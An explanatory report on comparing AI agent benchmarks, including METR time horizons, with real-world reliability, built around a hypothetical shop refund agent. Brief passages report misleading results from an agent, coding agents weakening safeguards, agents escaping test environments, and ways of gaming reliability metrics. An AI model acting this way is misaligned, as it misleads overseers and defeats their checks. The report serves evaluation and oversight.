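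The human times are imprecise too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. He considers the choice of tasks an even larger source of uncertainty. When he left out the public tasks, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because the model had done unusually well on a few of them.

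ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks through the calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all the models equally doesn't change their measured rate of improvement.

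The trend's future course is harder to predict. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four statistical models that matched the existing data equally well but gave very different forecasts. It also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten. The horizon can change greatly depending on whether 80% refers to the success rate on a task of typical difficulty for its length or to the average over easy and hard tasks of that length. Someone who gives an agent every task that comes in needs the average, which is lower at short lengths because some short tasks are unexpectedly hard.

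Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. Kwa reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similarly large gap between METR-based estimates and work inside OpenAI and Google. A company that plans to give an agent long jobs should therefore measure success on its own jobs, grouped by length, and report the number of different jobs in each group. If it tests 50 day-long jobs and the agent completes them all, the agent could still fail on nearly 6% of such work.

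## Comparing benchmark results with real use and reporting them

The benchmark predicts that the online shop's refund agent will get about 40 of its 2,000 daily requests wrong. Before the shop stops reviewing refunds, it can check this prediction by testing the agent on real requests without letting its mistakes reach customers.

The safest method is a shadow trial. An employee handles each request as usual while the agent works on a copy of the conversation, and the scaffold records the refund the agent would have sent. No customer is at risk, but the agent can't ask its own questions, because the customer is replying to the employee. The next step is a reviewed trial, in which the agent talks to the customer and an employee approves or rejects each refund. This tests the whole job, but the employee may approve a plausible amount without working out the right one. For a random sample of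 requests, the employee should therefore decide on the refund before seeing the agent's proposal. A second employee should judge some of the same requests. If the two employees disagree about one request in 100, the trial can't show that the agent is right 99.95% of the time.

For each request, the log should contain the kind of request, the versions of the model, scaffold and policy, the agent's proposed action and confidence, the employee's decision, and the cost. The shop also needs to be able to add to the log later, since it will learn of some mistakes only when a customer complains or disputes a charge.

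Suppose a five-day reviewed trial gives these results. The forecasts come from the shop's test of 500 tasks.

| Kind of request | Requests in the trial | Forecast failure rate (95% interval) | Forecast failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary return | 7,000 | 1% (0.1% to 3.6%) | 70 | 84 |
| Partial refund or voucher | 2,000 | 3% (0.6% to 8.5%) | 60 | 240 |
| Ruled out by policy | 900 | 5% (1.6% to 11.3%) | 45 | 36 |
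| Above $500 | 100 | 25% (17% to 35%) | 25 | 28 |

The agent failed 388 times, against a forecast of 200. Nearly all of the excess came from partial refunds and vouchers, where the actual failure rate of 12% was well outside the forecast interval. The other three results fell within their forecast intervals, but those intervals were wide. The one for ordinary returns ran from about 8 failures to 250.

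### Finding the cause of a difference

| Result of the trial | Likely cause | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind of request fails as often as forecast, but the total is wrong | The mix of requests | Reweight the benchmark with the trial's mix |
| One kind fails more often, and the failures have something in common | Missing tasks | Rebuild the failed requests as tasks; the agent should fail those too |
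| The agent succeeds on the rebuilt requests | A test environment that is too easy | Compare tool errors, delays and customers' messages in the two sets of logs |
| Employees reject work that the grader would pass | The grader | Have the grader judge trial runs, and employees judge benchmark runs |
| The forecast is right at first and wrong later | A change over time | Run the original benchmark again |

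In the example, suppose 180 of the 240 failures involve vouchers that had expired since the purchase, and the benchmark contains no expired vouchers. The other 60 match the forecast. If the agent also fails when testers recreate the expired-voucher requests, the sample of tasks was at fault. If the benchmark had instead contained expired vouchers and the grader had passed the agent's wrong refunds, the grader would have been at fault.

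When failures increase over time, rerunning the original benchmark helps show why. A lower score suggests that the model or scaffold has changed, while an unchanged score suggests that the requests have, perhaps because customers have learned what the agent will agree to.

After the testers add the missing tasks to the benchmark, the shop needs a new trial. The corrected benchmark will fit the old trial because the testers used it to make the corrections, so that fit doesn't show that the next forecast will be better.

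### Agents' success on real work at OpenAI and Google

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. AI companies can now compare these horizons with how their own employees use agents.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished the tasks its researchers delegated, without anyone stepping in:

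| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

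Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) similarly found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. It also found that people remained involved even where agents had automated parts of the research. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

Naam argues that such data contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, benchmark-based estimates of the time horizon are 33 times as long as the horizon for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Other ratios he gives imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict.

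OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each band of task lengths gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon hardly grew, although the 50% horizon more than doubled. October's 80% horizon is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. But the 80% figures could be far off, because each month's curve has only two points and has to extend to tasks much shorter than either band.

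The gap is still large at the 50% horizon, which needs much less extrapolation. On METR's new tasks, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a 50% horizon of about a working week, roughly 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes for OpenAI's internal work.

### The case against the comparison

The benchmark horizons and the internal ones measure different things, though. Naam's benchmark horizons are estimates inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, rather than METR's own measurements. One estimate for the best model in September is an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, although METR had warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

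The human times may not be comparable either. METR says a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer with little context could do in two hours. If OpenAI's estimates instead assume one of its own researchers, who already knows the project, they will be shorter for the same work. If a newcomer would need five times as long, OpenAI's 12 minutes become an hour, and the ratio falls from 33 to about 7.

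OpenAI's measure of success has also changed. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published in September, explains that an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded and that the results exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. In the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The October figures count only tasks finished without help. If people were still stepping in that often, counting tasks finished with help would raise the 35% to more than 70%. The higher figure is useful for planning supervised work, but someone who wants to leave the agent alone needs the lower one.

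Some delegated tasks may also be impossible, an objection that Naam takes up in an addendum. A benchmark designer tries to remove such tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length.

Ratios of short horizons are unstable too. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks barely get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, and both internal horizons are in that range. If the same is true of OpenAI's work, a slightly higher success rate could move its horizon from 12 minutes to 30 and reduce the ratio from 33 to 13.

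It is also unclear how much OpenAI's agents improved. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so choosing more suitable tasks could explain part of the rise from March to October.

Still, agents very probably do worse on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI says so, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which adds that people disagree about how to interpret the gap. The size of the gap is much less certain, since changing one assumption can reduce the ratio from 33 to 7. A buyer shouldn't divide published horizons by 33, or any other fixed number, because success varies so much with the kind of work.

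### Work that people would accept

Work can also look finished and still be unusable. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged models' work by the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

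In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A grader that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a written result would have passed the work.

The choice of tasks makes the agents look worse, though. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Like many benchmark designers, they kept the hard tasks, so their results don't show how much of Epoch's work agents can do.

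Kirgis and colleagues cite a rejection rate of about half for code solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests. At that rate, an agent that scores 80% produces acceptable code for about 40% of the tasks. But a rejected solution may need five minutes' work or a complete rewrite, so a trial should record whether people used the agent's work unchanged, corrected it or threw it away, and how long the corrections took.

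Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Some of the ratings came from Claude. The share can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates, and it doesn't show how often Claude would have succeeded alone.

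### A one-page report

Someone who didn't run the tests can judge an agent only from what the testers publish. The following report on a hypothetical refund agent would fit on one page. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Refund Agent 3.2; model version of October 12; scaffold 1.8; medium effort; temperature 0.7; can look up orders and send refunds |
| Supported use | Drafting refunds for an employee to approve |
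| Test dates | November 9–13, 2026, by the shop's own staff |
| Task population | Refund requests by chat in English, from September's log of 2,000 a day; no photographs |
| Tasks and runs | 500 tasks, one run each; 100 further tasks in the daily mix, five runs each, plus one run under each of three changed conditions |
| Forecast success rate | 98.0% (96.8% to 99.2%), or about 40 failures a day |
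| Success by kind of request | Ordinary 99% (96.4% to 99.9%); partial or voucher 97% (91.5% to 99.4%); ruled out by policy 95% (88.7% to 98.4%); above $500, 75% (65.3% to 83.1%) |
| Consistency | 95 of 100 tasks always solved (88.7 to 98.4), 4 sometimes, 1 never |
| Robustness | Customers' own wording: −2 points (−6 to +2); payment timeouts: 0 (−4 to +4); missing order data: −14 (−21 to −7) |
| Predictability | Average confidence 97%, against 93% success in the 500 runs (90.4% to 95.1%); discrimination 0.81 (0.73 to 0.89) |
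| Harm | Expected loss without review $6,750 a day ($4,650 to $8,850); customer data disclosed in 0 of 500 runs (at most 0.6%) |
| Cheating | One attempt in 500 runs (at most 1.1%), counted as a failure |
| Grader | Staff read all 35 failures and 100 passes, and changed no verdicts |
| Examples of failure | Sent $100 to a card when the customer had paid $40 of it by voucher; refunded a whole $740 order for one missing part; believed a customer's delivery date without checking it |
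| Real requests | November 16–20: 96.1% of 10,000 correct (95.7% to 96.5%); expired vouchers, absent from the test, caused 180 of the 388 failures |
| Cost | 19 cents per run on average; $247 for the whole test |
| Results per task | Attached file with the result and log of every run |
| Expiry | February 13, 2027, or any earlier change of model, scaffold, tools or policy |

A leaderboard would normally show only the 93%, but a buyer needs the results for each kind of request to adjust that figure to the daily mix of requests. The buyer also needs the failure examples, since a shop that never issues vouchers can ignore some of them. The expiry date prevents anyone from using the report to sell a later, untested version.

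### The Princeton comments on NIST's draft

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance on running and reporting benchmarks, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. Researchers at Princeton commented on the initial public draft on March 31, 2026. Their letter, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, draws on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues.

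The draft already advises testers to record their settings, consider publishing results for individual items, and qualify their claims. It mainly covers capability, however, and the Princeton researchers want it to make reliability a separate objective. They ask NIST to:

- require several runs of each task, which the draft treats mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty
- have testers vary the wording, environment and tools, and ask agents for their confidence
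- recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as averages
- present the release of logs as a precondition for judging safety, and not only as a help to people repeating the test
- have testers state whether a result supports use with a person involved or fully autonomous use

The last request is the easiest to satisfy and may be the most useful. The researchers give the example of an agent with 90% accuracy, which may be good enough to assist a person but not to replace one. Requiring repeated runs of every task is more questionable, because testers with a small budget often learn more from adding tasks than from repeating them. They could repeat only a random subset of the tasks.

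The letter also says that the researchers' metrics can help put NIST's existing commitment to reliability into practice. But NIST uses the strict engineering definition of reliability, which Rabanser and colleagues chose not to use for agents. For the refund desk, where the shop knows the mix of requests, NIST could ask directly for the probability that the agent runs for a given period without failing.

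### Thresholds and staged release

The Princeton researchers point out that aircraft systems have to meet reliability targets before they enter service, and that these targets depend on how serious a failure would be. A company can do the same for an agent by setting a required success rate for each kind of action. It should set these rates before seeing the results and compare them with the lower end of each interval. Otherwise, it could release the agent because of a lucky result on a small test.

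An agent that meets a threshold can be given the work gradually. Suppose the shop first lets the agent handle 5% of ordinary returns, or 70 a day, on its own, and an employee checks them the next day. At the failure rate from the trial, the agent would issue about six wrong refunds a week, at a cost of about $300.

These 70 returns add little to the estimate of the failure rate. To hand over all 1,400 ordinary returns and expect no more than one failure a day, the shop would need to see about 4,200 in a row without a failure. That would take 60 days at 70 a day, but three days if it also counted the returns that employees still review. The unsupervised returns are useful for finding problems that employees would otherwise catch, such as a refund that goes out twice because no employee was there to notice the first.

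The shop should also decide in advance when to stop. Thirteen or more wrong refunds in a week would be a reasonable signal to return to full review, because the chance of that many is less than 1% if the failure rate hasn't changed. A disclosure of customer data should stop the agent immediately. The shop needs enough trained employees to take over. It could easily find someone to handle 70 returns at short notice, but 1,400 would be difficult if it had already let its refund staff go.

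### Incident reports

A trial is unlikely to include the rarest failures, so the shop should keep recording failures after release. The Princeton researchers suggest modeling such records on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects anonymous reports in a standard form. They also suggest matching each AI incident to a dimension of reliability, to show which kinds of test might have caught it.

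A useful incident record for the refund agent would include the versions in use, the sequence of actions, the damage, and whether the benchmark had a similar task. If it didn't, the shop should add one. The records should also include mistakes that an employee caught in time, because they are more common and may have the same causes.

Some companies already publish reports of incidents. EconoTimes mentions an October 20 OpenAI report on two internal coding agents that weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. But publishing has risks. EconoTimes also reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from test environments. A company that expects its records to end up in court has a reason to keep fewer, which is an argument for anonymous reporting.

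Incident counts can't be used to rank companies, because a company will find more incidents if it looks harder or has more users. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of runs, which incident reports seldom include.

### When metrics become targets

Publishing a measure gives developers a reason to improve the number by whatever means is easiest. Hong and colleagues compare models trained for a benchmark to a high-school student taught to pass the SAT. Reliability measures have the same weakness, and some are easy to improve without making the agent any more useful:

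| Target | Easy way to meet it | Figure to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Few failures when acting alone | Pass nearly every request to a person | Share of requests passed on |
| High outcome consistency | Always fail the hard tasks | Number of tasks always, sometimes and never solved |
| Few human interventions | Delegate easier tasks, or discourage people from stepping in | Mix of tasks, and mistakes found afterwards |
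| High approval by reviewers | Write more persuasive explanations | Results from reviewers who decide before seeing the agent's answer |

Publishing a second figure makes these tricks easier to see, but developers can eventually tune an agent to both figures. Results from real requests are harder to manipulate if someone other than the developer records them. If the agent's benchmark score rises from 98% to 99.5% over a year but employees still correct as many of its refunds, the shop should rely on the correction count and replace the benchmark's tasks.
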